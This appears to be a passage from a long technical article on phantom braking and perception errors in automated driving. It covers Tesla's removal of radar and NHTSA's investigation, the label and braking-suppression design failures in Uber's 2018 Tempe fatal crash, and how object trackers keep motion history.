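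Musk's question is fair, because each simple rule for combining two sensors has a drawback. Suppose that each sensor misses 10 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of scenes, and that their errors are unrelated. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 1 per cent of obstacles, but false alarms rise to about 2 per cent of scenes. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent, but it misses 19 per cent of obstacles. If it follows the camera whenever the two disagree, the radar never changes the decision and could be removed.

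A system could adjust how much it relies on each sensor to suit the situation, favoring radar in fog and the camera near bridges. Marc Pollefeys, a professor at ETH Zurich, argues more generally in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that three different sensors are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

Karpathy supported his argument with recorded drives. According to *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk, false slowdowns at bridges had been very common with the older software. Manhole covers could return a stronger signal than the car in front. When the car in front braked hard, the radar repeatedly lost track of it and found it again, so the Tesla braked harshly too. Yoney (2021), in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru*, also lists "a shadow created by an overpass" among the radar's problems. But radar does not detect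 sunlight, so the bridge itself is the more likely cause.

On another comparison drive, the older radar-and-camera system detected a stationary vehicle at 110 metres, while the camera-only system began to slow at 180 metres. At 30 metres per second, stopping within 110 metres takes steady braking of 0.42 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stopping within 180 metres takes 0.25 g, which is much more comfortable. Members posting in the Tesla Motors Club thread *Elon tweets "pure vision" will solve phantom braking* noticed that the camera's detection flickered at first and became steady only at around 145 metres. Stopping from there would still take only 0.32 g.

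These examples are less convincing as evidence against radar in general, because Karpathy chose them and the radar software they show was not the best Tesla could have built. The forum quotes him as saying that engineers could adjust the tracker to stop it losing objects, but that this would take effort away from a better approach. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* reports that the camera-only system had higher precision (the share of its detections that were real) and higher recall (the share of real objects it detected). Tesla produced both figures, and they compare the new system only with the old one.

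Musk's objection seems to have been narrower than the tweet suggests. Electrek (2023), which spoke to him around the time of the change, writes that he was mostly frustrated with the radars' quality and still believed higher-resolution ones would help.

Tesla still used radar to train its camera network, although the network ran without radar once in a car. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes how the company trained the network on a million ten-second videos, labelled with the distance and speed of each object. Radar data helped to produce and check those labels. More than 200 automatic triggers picked out difficult recordings, including ones in which the camera and the radar disagreed.

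### Shadows and misjudged distances

A camera-based system has little trouble detecting that a bridge is above the road, but the bridge's shadow is harder to interpret because it is dark, has sharp edges and lies across the lane.

Suppose a shadow extends 15 metres along the road, starting 40 metres ahead of a camera mounted 1.4 metres above the ground. The line of sight from the camera to the far edge, 55 metres away, passes 38 centimetres above the near edge. In a single image, the shadow therefore covers the same rows of pixels as a dark object 38 centimetres tall lying across the lane at the near edge. Colour and texture can help distinguish the two, but strong sunlight may leave little detail inside the shadow.

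As with the moon, the car can test what it sees by moving. Ten metres further on, a solid object would still be 38 centimetres tall, while the shadow would match an object 47 centimetres tall. But in the camera from the moon example, the difference is only about four pixels, and a bump in the road could easily hide it. The car also has no time to wait for a clearer view. At 30 metres per second, it needs about 57 metres to stop even with hard braking of 0.8 g, so if the dark band were a real obstacle, it would already be too close.

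Misjudged distance can cause sudden braking even when the system has correctly recognised a car ahead. On a flat road, software can estimate distance from how far below the horizon an object touches the ground. With the same camera, the tyres of a car 60 metres ahead appear 1.34 degrees below the horizon. If a bump tips the nose up by half a degree and the software fails to correct for it, the tyres appear 1.84 degrees below the assumed horizon, and the estimate drops to 44 metres. Tracking should smooth out a single jump, but a longer error could make the car ahead appear to be braking hard.

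Tesla has not published which visual cues its network uses. Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell University, told IEEE Spectrum that the front cameras are too close together to measure distance by triangulation, so the network probably learns depth from large numbers of images. In an example from Leaf Jiang, whose company NODAR sells a system based on triangulation, an adult at 50 metres can look the same size as a child at 25 metres. If the software mistook the adult for a child, it would place the pedestrian at half the true distance.

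Before Tesla removed radar, some of its engineers feared there would be more accidents if raindrops or bright sunlight obscured the cameras, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. The article draws on the Washington Post's interviews with former employees.

### What the federal investigation found

On 16 February 2022 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22002, into sudden braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It had received 354 complaints by then and estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars. Owners said the cars slowed rapidly without warning, at random and often several times in one drive.

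The complaints had begun to rise the previous autumn. Observational Epidemiology (2023), a blog that quotes the Washington Post's reporting, gives 34 complaints over 22 months and then 107 in three months, an increase from about 1.5 a month to 36. About 250 more arrived in the two weeks after the Post covered the problem. Electrek puts that coverage a few weeks before the investigation, so many of the complaints NHTSA had when it opened the case may have come from owners who had just read about the problem. But publicity can't explain the autumn increase if that came before the coverage.

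By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data, the number of complaints had reached 758. When the agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, it had 1,182 complaints and a further 25,731 reports supplied by Tesla. The public complaints were therefore less than a twentieth of the total. The investigation by then covered 695,000 cars, which works out to one report to Tesla for every 27 cars and one complaint to the agency for every 588, although one owner may have reported several times.

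In a typical event, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane, according to NHTSA. Many owners mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

A phantom braking event that cuts speed by 15 mph (6.7 m/s) over two seconds is a deceleration of 3.35 m/s², or about 0.34 g. This is firm braking, though well short of an emergency stop. The gentlest combination in NHTSA's range, 10 mph over three seconds, is 0.15 g. The harshest, 20 mph in one second, would be 0.91 g, which is close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, so it was probably rare.

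Some owners described more severe braking than the typical case. FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* quotes a Model Y owner whose car slowed from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, a deceleration of at least 0.5 g. The owner reported almost losing control.

NHTSA identified no collisions and judged that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause one. A rough calculation supports this for the typical event. If the driver behind brakes in the same way but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres (6.7 m/s × 1.5 s). At 70 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 31 metres, which is enough, but one following a third of a second behind has only 10 metres and would hit the Tesla.

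The agency also distinguished these events from automatic emergency braking, a safety feature that works whether or not Autopilot is on and gives audible and visible warnings when it acts. Owners' accounts don't always fit this division. In a complaint reproduced in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11479245*, a driver using Autopilot between San Diego and Tucson had several sudden slowdowns in each direction, the first of which also set off the collision alert.

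Complaints alone can't prove that nothing was there, because a driver may overlook a real hazard. NHTSA's second request for data, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), mentions better evidence: 148 clips that had already been reviewed and "determined to be false positive slowdowns events", apparently in one of Tesla's own investigations. NHTSA asked for the speeds and deceleration in each clip. For the owners' reports, it also asked which target the system had detected. The answer would help to show whether a given car had reacted to a shadow, a distant vehicle or something else.

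The answers are mostly not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla sought permanent secrecy for everything it had marked confidential in its final response. It argued that the material would show competitors how its software works and how it investigates incidents, and that hostile people could use it to smear the brand. The argument about competitors is reasonable for details of the software, but less persuasive for a list of what the software identified as obstacles when the cars braked, which would be useful to owners and of limited use to a rival.

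According to NHTSA's closing summary, some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the removal of radar in mid-2021. This fits the former employees' account in the Washington Post that cars began stopping for imaginary hazards soon after the change. However, Tesla was also expanding its test of Full Self-Driving from thousands to tens of thousands of drivers in the same period, so more people were using new software. Carscoops reports that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, thought the loss of radar was a big part of the problem but not the only cause.

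Karpathy's argument and the complaints can both be right. Removing radar would have ended false braking caused by radar echoes from bridges. It would also have made the car depend on a new network's distance estimates, with nothing to check them against when a shadow looked solid. The public figures do not separate events by cause, so they can't show how many bridge errors disappeared or how many shadow errors replaced them.

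### Why the complaints declined

Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected slowing, in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, but these counts don't show whether the updates caused the decline.

The timing of the complaints doesn't fit very well with the idea that the updates fixed the problem. The agency received 404 complaints between opening its investigation in February 2022 and sending its letter in May, when the updates were reaching cars. If the later incident counts refer to the same kind of complaint, about 357 more arrived between that letter and the end of 2023, or about 18 a month. The monthly average then dropped below four in 2024. The updates may still have helped, since owners may have complained late about earlier events, and publicity peaked in early 2022. But the updates did not end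 the problem at once, and later software probably contributed to the decline.

The investigation also followed a single group of cars as they aged. An owner whose car brakes for shadows may complain once and then get used to it, stop using Autopilot on certain roads or sell the car. News coverage also faded. All of this would reduce complaints even if the cars kept braking just as often.

The closing summary doesn't give the distance driven with the system on, which is needed to calculate a rate of events. It also omits results for the newer cars, model years 2023 and 2024, that NHTSA had asked Tesla to include for comparison. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how Tesla's current software performs in its current cars.

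Even so, complaints fell from hundreds in a few months to three in half a year. Boredom and resale are unlikely to explain the whole drop, so these cars probably brake falsely less often than they did in 2022, though how much less is unknown. In the investigation as a whole, Tesla supplied about 22 reports for each complaint made to NHTSA. If that ratio still held, the three incidents in 2026 would correspond to around 65 reports to the company.

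NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low and reports had declined. It stated that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it reserved the right to act later.

### A recall, a pile-up and other makes

One well-known episode of false braking by Teslas was probably caused by a fault rather than a misreading. In autumn 2021 Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving test software because of false collision warnings and unexpected braking, according to TechYes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*. The recall that followed, 21V846, addressed a communication failure between two chips in the car's computer that could make the software miscalculate other vehicles' speeds. This would have felt to the driver just like braking for a shadow, but Tesla could fix it with a software update. Some of the early complaints to NHTSA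 may describe this fault.

The finding of no collisions applies only to the Model 3 and Model Y, the cars PE22002 covered. In November 2022 a Tesla Model S, which was outside the investigation, slowed abruptly on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, and eight vehicles crashed. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on. The crash shows what sudden slowing can do in dense traffic, where the gaps are shorter than in the calculation above. It is not a confirmed case of phantom braking, since a car can slow down for reasons other than a perception error.

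Other manufacturers have received similar complaints, mostly about automatic emergency braking. NHTSA began investigating Nissan's Rogue in 2019. Nissan had already linked false braking to railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights, metal structures of the kind that can cause false radar detections. In February 2022, the same month as the Tesla case, the agency opened an investigation into Honda's Accord and CR-V. Some of the Honda complaints did allege crashes.

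False braking is therefore not limited to Tesla or to cars without radar. The complaint totals don't show which make is worst, because the systems work differently. Emergency braking is always on but should act only when a crash is imminent, while Autopilot adjusts the car's speed continuously and so has many more opportunities to slow down for no reason. Emergency systems can also brake much harder, so they may do more damage even with fewer false alarms.

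### The cost of fewer false alarms

Whether drivers mind false alarms depends partly on how rare they are. Suppose the system decides ten times a second whether to brake for an obstacle, and wrongly decides to brake once in ten million decisions. Ten million decisions take a million seconds, so the car brakes falsely about once every 278 hours.

Someone who used the system for an hour a day would experience false braking about once every nine months. One driver might tolerate that, but 695,000 cars each used for an hour a day would produce about 2,500 false brakings daily. The manufacturer would receive many complaints even if the system was right 99.99999 per cent of the time.

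To see what a higher threshold would cost in missed obstacles, suppose the system gives each scene a score. Scores for an empty road follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for a real obstacle follow a curve of the same width centred on 7. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then a threshold t gives

false alarms per decision = 1 − Φ(t)

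missed obstacles per decision = Φ(t − 7)

| Threshold | False alarms | Hours between false brakings | Obstacles missed in one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.20 | 1 in 10 million | 278 | 3.6% |
| 5.61 | 1 in 100 million | 2,778 | 8.3% |
| 6.00 | 1 in 1 billion | 27,778 | 16% |

In this example, making false alarms a hundred times rarer more than quadruples the misses. The numbers are invented and real scores do not follow such neat curves, but any system whose two sets of scores overlap has a similar trade-off. A better sensor or network reduces the overlap. If the obstacle curve were centred on 8 instead of 7, the lowest threshold in the table would miss only 0.26 per cent of obstacles, with no increase in false alarms. A radar that measured height well could have this effect at bridges.

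A car that misses an obstacle in one decision may still avoid it, because the system decides again a tenth of a second later. Designers can use these repeated decisions to reduce the trade-off. Suppose the car brakes only after three detections in a row. If errors in successive decisions were unrelated, each decision could have a false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 215, since 215 cubed is about ten million. The threshold could then drop to 2.6, and the system would miss fewer than one obstacle in 50,000 in its first three decisions. Waiting for three detections would delay braking by two-tenths of a second, in which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels six metres.

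Waiting for repeated detections works well against phantom braking caused by flickers and stray reflections, but much less well when the cause is a shadow or an overpass. A bridge returns an echo in every radar snapshot, and a shadow stays dark in every image until the car reaches it, so a system that misreads either one once will probably misread it again a tenth of a second later.

A designer can also make false alarms less harmful instead of less frequent. Tesla's 2016 plan to start with gentle braking did this, as did Uber's one-second suppression of emergency braking, at much greater risk. Gentle braking does little harm if the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, and it gives the system time to collect more evidence. But if the obstacle is real, the car has used up some of its stopping distance. At 30 metres per second, one second of braking at 0.2 g instead of 0.8 g leaves the car about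 3 metres further ahead and travelling at 28 metres per second instead of 22. It then needs about another 50 metres to stop at 0.8 g, compared with 31 metres if it had braked that hard from the start.

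## The changing labels in the Tempe crash record

Uber's one-second suppression of emergency braking was one of several design rules that mattered in the Tempe crash of 18 March 2018. Just before 10 p.m., a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane, at about the 45 mph speed limit. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across the road from the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

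### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists each change in the system's label for Herzberg and in the path it predicted for her. The table below combines that timeline with the more precise speeds in the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The distances are calculated from those speeds and match the two distances the NTSB published to within about three metres.

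| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 110 m | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | 102 m | Other (by lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | 82 m | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | 74 to 52 m | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the lane to the left |
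| 2.6 | 44.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 m | Other (unknown) | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 4 m | Bicycle | Unchanged |

The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds, at first because the system had planned a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

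The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Both NTSB reports attribute this to the lack of a crosswalk where she was crossing, but the analysis in the final report casts doubt on that reason. Two other explanations seem plausible to an outsider: a person walking beside a bicycle has some features of two categories, and lidar returns from 100 metres away are usually sparse. The cameras may not have helped much either. She becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, although the software may have detected more than a viewer can see.

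Press reports repeated the crosswalk explanation. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, write that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. However, the NTSB writes in its final report's analysis that the system could detect and identify pedestrians, but would not assign them the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It attributes the missing label to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The analysis is probably right, because the system also had a rule for predicting the movements of pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have been pointless if it could never label anyone there a pedestrian.

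### How a label became a prediction

The goal that Uber's system used in predicting an object's path depended on the label:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally follow that lane.
- An "other" object had no goal. The system treated it as static, and as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The system might still predict a path from the person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

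Label changes did much more harm because the system stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's label changed. The NTSB gives no reason for this design. The engineers may have thought that a new label could mean the tracker had confused two objects, which would make the old positions misleading.

These rules explain most of the table. When lidar first detected Herzberg, the system treated her as a new object of unknown speed, even though radar had estimated a speed 0.4 seconds earlier. That estimate might not have helped much, because radar barely registers movement across its line of sight. For the next second, the system classified her as "other" and therefore treated her as static. When it changed the label to "vehicle", it discarded whatever positions lidar had collected. After another 0.3 seconds, it had enough history to predict a path again,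 and predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left.

For the next 1.1 seconds the label alternated between "vehicle" and "other". After each change the system treated her as static again, and whenever a label lasted long enough, the system again predicted that she would travel in the left-hand lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the system did not brake.

From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the system could build up a history. Herzberg walked well over a metre towards the car's lane in that time, yet the table shows no change in the predicted path after the 2.5-second mark. A steady label was clearly not enough when it was wrong. The system's assumption that a bicycle would follow its lane seems to have outweighed the evidence that she was moving sideways. The NTSB notes that path prediction used many factors, which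 its report doesn't describe, so the exact weighting is unknown.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed to "other" again. Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her on the right. The plan would have been sensible for a static object, but she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. Within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

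The label then returned to "bicycle", and the system registered an emergency because it detected a coming collision, but it still predicted her direction wrongly. It expected a bicycle to follow the lane it was in, and she was now in the car's lane, so it predicted that she would travel along that lane. It never predicted that she would cross the road.

### What her movement would have shown

A much simpler rule could have predicted the crash seconds earlier. We can estimate Herzberg's speed across the road from the lane widths the NTSB gives. The car's lane lay between about 10.2 and 14.3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. When radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from that kerb. If she was near the middle of the car's lane at impact, she covered about 9.3 metres in 5.6 seconds, or 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

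A third position in the NTSB's account provides a check on this estimate. At a steady 1.7 metres per second, she would have been 5.9 metres from the kerb 3.9 seconds before impact. The next lane began at about 6 metres, and the NTSB reports that she had just entered it.

At 4.2 seconds before impact, the car was 82 metres away and the pedestrian was about 5.3 metres from the kerb. If the system had ignored the labels and extended her movement in a straight line at the same pace, it would have predicted that 4.2 seconds later she would be 12.3 metres from the kerb, in the middle of the car's lane. Even if it had misjudged her speed by 20 per cent in either direction, the prediction would have been between 10.9 and 13.7 metres, which is still in the lane.

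The classifier kept changing Herzberg's label and never found the right one, but the system lost information about her motion because of a separate error in the rules. Lidar measured her position throughout, and a tracker can keep an object's past positions when its label changes. The engineers' rule instead discarded that history with each new label.

Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, made much the same distinction in a mailing-list message quoted in Driscoll's *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019). He wrote from a press account, before the NTSB published its final report. Ladkin pointed out that a system which restarts an object's trajectory each time its label changes cannot apply a rule like "whatever this is, we are going to hit it". In his view, an ordinary search for hazards during design would have found this problem, as well as the lack of any provision for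 people crossing away from a crosswalk.

A stable classifier would have prevented the crash only if it had settled on the right label. If it had called Herzberg "other" throughout, the system would have treated her as static until she was in front of the car. With a steady "bicycle" or "vehicle" label, the system would probably have kept predicting that she would follow the left-hand lane, as it did during the second when the label held. A steady "pedestrian" label might have worked, because the system could then have used her measured speed. But if that label had kept changing to others and back, the system would have had no goal or tracking history for her.

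### When the car could still have stopped

Uber had limited the system's deceleration to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration could build up, to 5 m/s³. Full braking therefore took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to develop. The stopping distance from 45 mph (20.1 m/s) includes the distance travelled during those 1.4 seconds and the distance travelled at full braking.

While the braking builds up, the car travels

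20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 = 25.9 metres

and loses (5 × 1.4²)/2 = 4.9 metres per second, which leaves it travelling at 15.2. At full braking it then needs

15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.5 metres

The total is about 42 metres. The car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds at 45 mph, so to stop in time it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before it would have reached her. (Stopping itself takes longer, about 3.6 seconds, because the car covers the ground more slowly as it brakes.)

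While the system could still stop the car, it labelled Herzberg "vehicle", "other" and, for a first spell of one second, "bicycle". The last chance to stop passed during that spell, while the system was predicting that she would stay in the lane to the left. When it labelled her "other" again 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was 28 metres away and needed about 40 metres to stop. The final two changes of label came too late to affect whether the car could stop within Uber's limits.

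The car could have stopped without braking hard if it had started braking 4.2 seconds before impact, when it was 82 metres away. A steady deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of the maximum Uber allowed, would have been enough.

Slowing down could have prevented the crash even after it was too late to stop. Herzberg was walking at about 1.7 metres per second, so if the car had arrived a second later, she would have been close to the far edge of its lane.

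### One second without braking

According to the NTSB, Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding its limit on braking or jerk. When the system detected one, it suppressed its planned braking for one second. During that time, the system could check whether the hazard was real and calculate another path, or the operator could take over.

Uber added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and that worry was reasonable. In the message Driscoll quotes, Ladkin argues that a car that often brakes hard when a human driver wouldn't is more likely to be hit from behind. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB's summary of the records doesn't show how many of these followed needless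 braking.

The system's response after that second is harder to defend. If the car could still avoid the collision within its limits, it would brake as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, but it would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

According to the NTSB, the system alerted the operator only when the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car about four metres from Herzberg. IEEE Spectrum reports instead that the system alerted her and returned control to her as the suppression began. The NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

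At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. If it had started braking then, without the delay but within Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, because the brakes would have taken nearly all the remaining time to build up force.

The car could brake much harder than this. Tempe police found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. At that rate it would have needed 21 metres to stop, just less than the distance it had left. Real brakes don't reach full force instantly, so it would probably still have hit her. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at around 15 mph, with about a seventh of the energy of an impact at 39 mph. These figures are rough, because an error of a tenth of a second in the timeline moves the car by two metres, but they suggest that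 the restrictions on braking made the crash much worse, even if they didn't cause it.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Ladkin is sympathetic to the decision to disable the Volvo's system, because running two safety systems together requires analysing every way they could interact. But disabling it left the operator as the only backup during the second when Uber's system was designed not to brake.

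Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The NTSB also cites a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which the same model of car either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. This makes Volvo's result more believable, although a dummy on a test track is easier to predict than a person on a road.

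### Uber's changes and its simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December. By then, its software used all of an object's earlier positions to predict its path, even after a change of label, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also shortened and then removed the suppression of braking, and it let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't avoid. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and the companies had agreed which system would take priority.

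The limit on jerk rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 m/s², the car would reach full braking in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4, and its stopping distance from 45 mph would fall from 42 to about 32 metres.

The NTSB asked Uber to estimate what these changes would have done, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version detected Herzberg and correctly labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software also predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than four seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 80 metres away and could have stopped comfortably.

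Uber's simulation is weaker evidence than the crash timeline. Uber ran it on software developed after the crash, and the NTSB reports the result without describing an independent check. The new version also contained other changes, and it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the old one never did. The simulation therefore can't show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough without a better classifier. The lane calculation above suggests it would have been, but only if the rest of the system had acted on the prediction.

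Uber also told the NTSB that removing the suppression had not led to more false alarms. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, the car could stop in about 16 metres even under the old braking limits, so it had much more time to confirm a hazard before it had to brake. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the same software would have braked falsely at 45 mph in Tempe.

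### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show at the time. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

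An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking at any time in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached Herzberg. That estimate looks cautious, because two seconds before impact the car was still about 38 metres away and needed only about 21 metres to stop under full braking. Investigators who visited the site at night found the road much better lit than it appears in the dashcam footage, which can give the impression that nobody could have seen her.

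The Board found that Uber contributed to the crash because it had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing its operators, and about five months before the crash it had gone from two operators in each car to one. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. Beene and Levin report that Uber said it did have safety policies, though not a formal plan, and that it regretted the crash and had made critical improvements.

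Two other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The Board addressed the changing labels in a finding separate from its statement of probable cause, which does not mention them. It found that Uber did not adequately manage the risks of its system's known kinds of limitation, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The Board treated such errors as normal in a system under development and criticised Uber for having too little protection against them. Uber had good reason to expect someone to cross there. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting jaywalkers, and its training course included pedestrian dummies that crossed the road in front of the car.

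## Keeping hold of one object over time

Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed, but a tracker can store positions and labels separately. *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker for driving data that stores 17 numbers for an object at each moment. Seven give its category, and the other ten give its position, heading, size, velocity and confidence score.

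### Predicting a path without a label

Most trackers repeat a short cycle each time new detections arrive. Suppose a woman is walking across a road, and the tracker has estimates of her distance x from the left kerb and her speed v away from it. If her speed stays constant, then after a time Δt her position should be

x_predicted = x + v × Δt

The tracker looks for a new detection near this point. If it finds one at position z, the prediction was off by r = z − x_predicted, and the tracker uses r to correct both estimates:

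x_new = x_predicted + α × r

v_new = v + β × r / Δt

The weights α and β determine how far a new detection shifts the estimates. A Kalman filter, the method behind many trackers, recalculates such weights at every step from the expected errors of the prediction and the detection. α is 0.5 when the two errors are equally large and falls to 0.2 when the detection's error is twice the prediction's, because the filter uses the squares of the errors.

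The table shows two seconds of tracking the woman, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. She walks at 1.5 metres per second, the detector misplaces her by up to 10 centimetres, and her label keeps changing. The first two detections give the starting speed.

| Time (s) | Label | Detected position (m) | Predicted position (m) | Corrected position (m) | Estimated speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Bicycle | 0.0 | – | 0.00 | – |
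| 0.5 | Vehicle | 0.8 | – | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | Bicycle | 1.4 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 1.5 | Other | 2.3 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 1.54 |
| 2.0 | Bicycle | 3.0 | 3.05 | 3.02 | 1.52 |

At the time of the table's last row, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 60 metres from her line of travel and will reach it in three seconds. By then she should be 3.02 + 1.52 × 3 = 7.6 metres from the kerb. If the car's lane runs from 6 to 9.5 metres from the kerb, the tracker has predicted a collision while there is still time to brake. The labels were wrong throughout, but this did not affect the prediction because the calculation uses only positions and speeds.

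The tracker's weak point is its assumption of constant speed. If the woman stops at 3 metres, the tracker still estimates her speed at 0.8 metres per second a second later. A larger β would correct the estimate sooner, but would also make it jump with every small error in her detected position. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) warns that boxes which shift or rotate between frames can lead to wrong speed estimates and unsafe decisions. In motor racing, where cars change direction very quickly, *A2RL Vmax* (2026) found that a standard tracker worked well on straights but often lost or confused cars in fast corners, which it attributes to the Kalman filter failing to keep up.

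Labels are still useful for tracking. Unlike a lorry, a pedestrian can stop or turn round within a step, so an object's category helps determine how far ahead a straight-line prediction is reliable.

### Matching, creating and deleting tracks

When several people are on the road, the tracker also has to match each detection to the right person. Assigning a detection to the wrong person is called an identity switch. The tracker then adds one person's position to another person's history, so the estimated speed can be badly wrong even if every detection was accurate.

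Identity switches remain common in crowds. *PlugTrack* (2025) combines Kalman predictions with learned patterns of movement. On MOT20, a set of pedestrian videos, this reduced one tracker's identity switches from 2,015 to 1,526. Zhang and colleagues use a different cue, the distances and angles between an object and its neighbours. Two people walking side by side may be hard to tell apart by position alone, but the one on the left usually stays to the left of the other.

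Many systems treat a new track as tentative until further detections confirm it, and delete a track that goes too long without a match.

Together, these two rules can remove a visible object from the output for several frames after the detector misses it in just one. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, uses the term "detector flicker" for a visible object whose score briefly drops below the threshold, perhaps because of blur or a change of light. If the tracker deletes the confirmed track at once, the object has to start again as tentative when its score recovers. *Albireo* keeps a confirmed track through such gaps if its score was recently high, but for no more than two frames in a row.

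### Why labels change between frames

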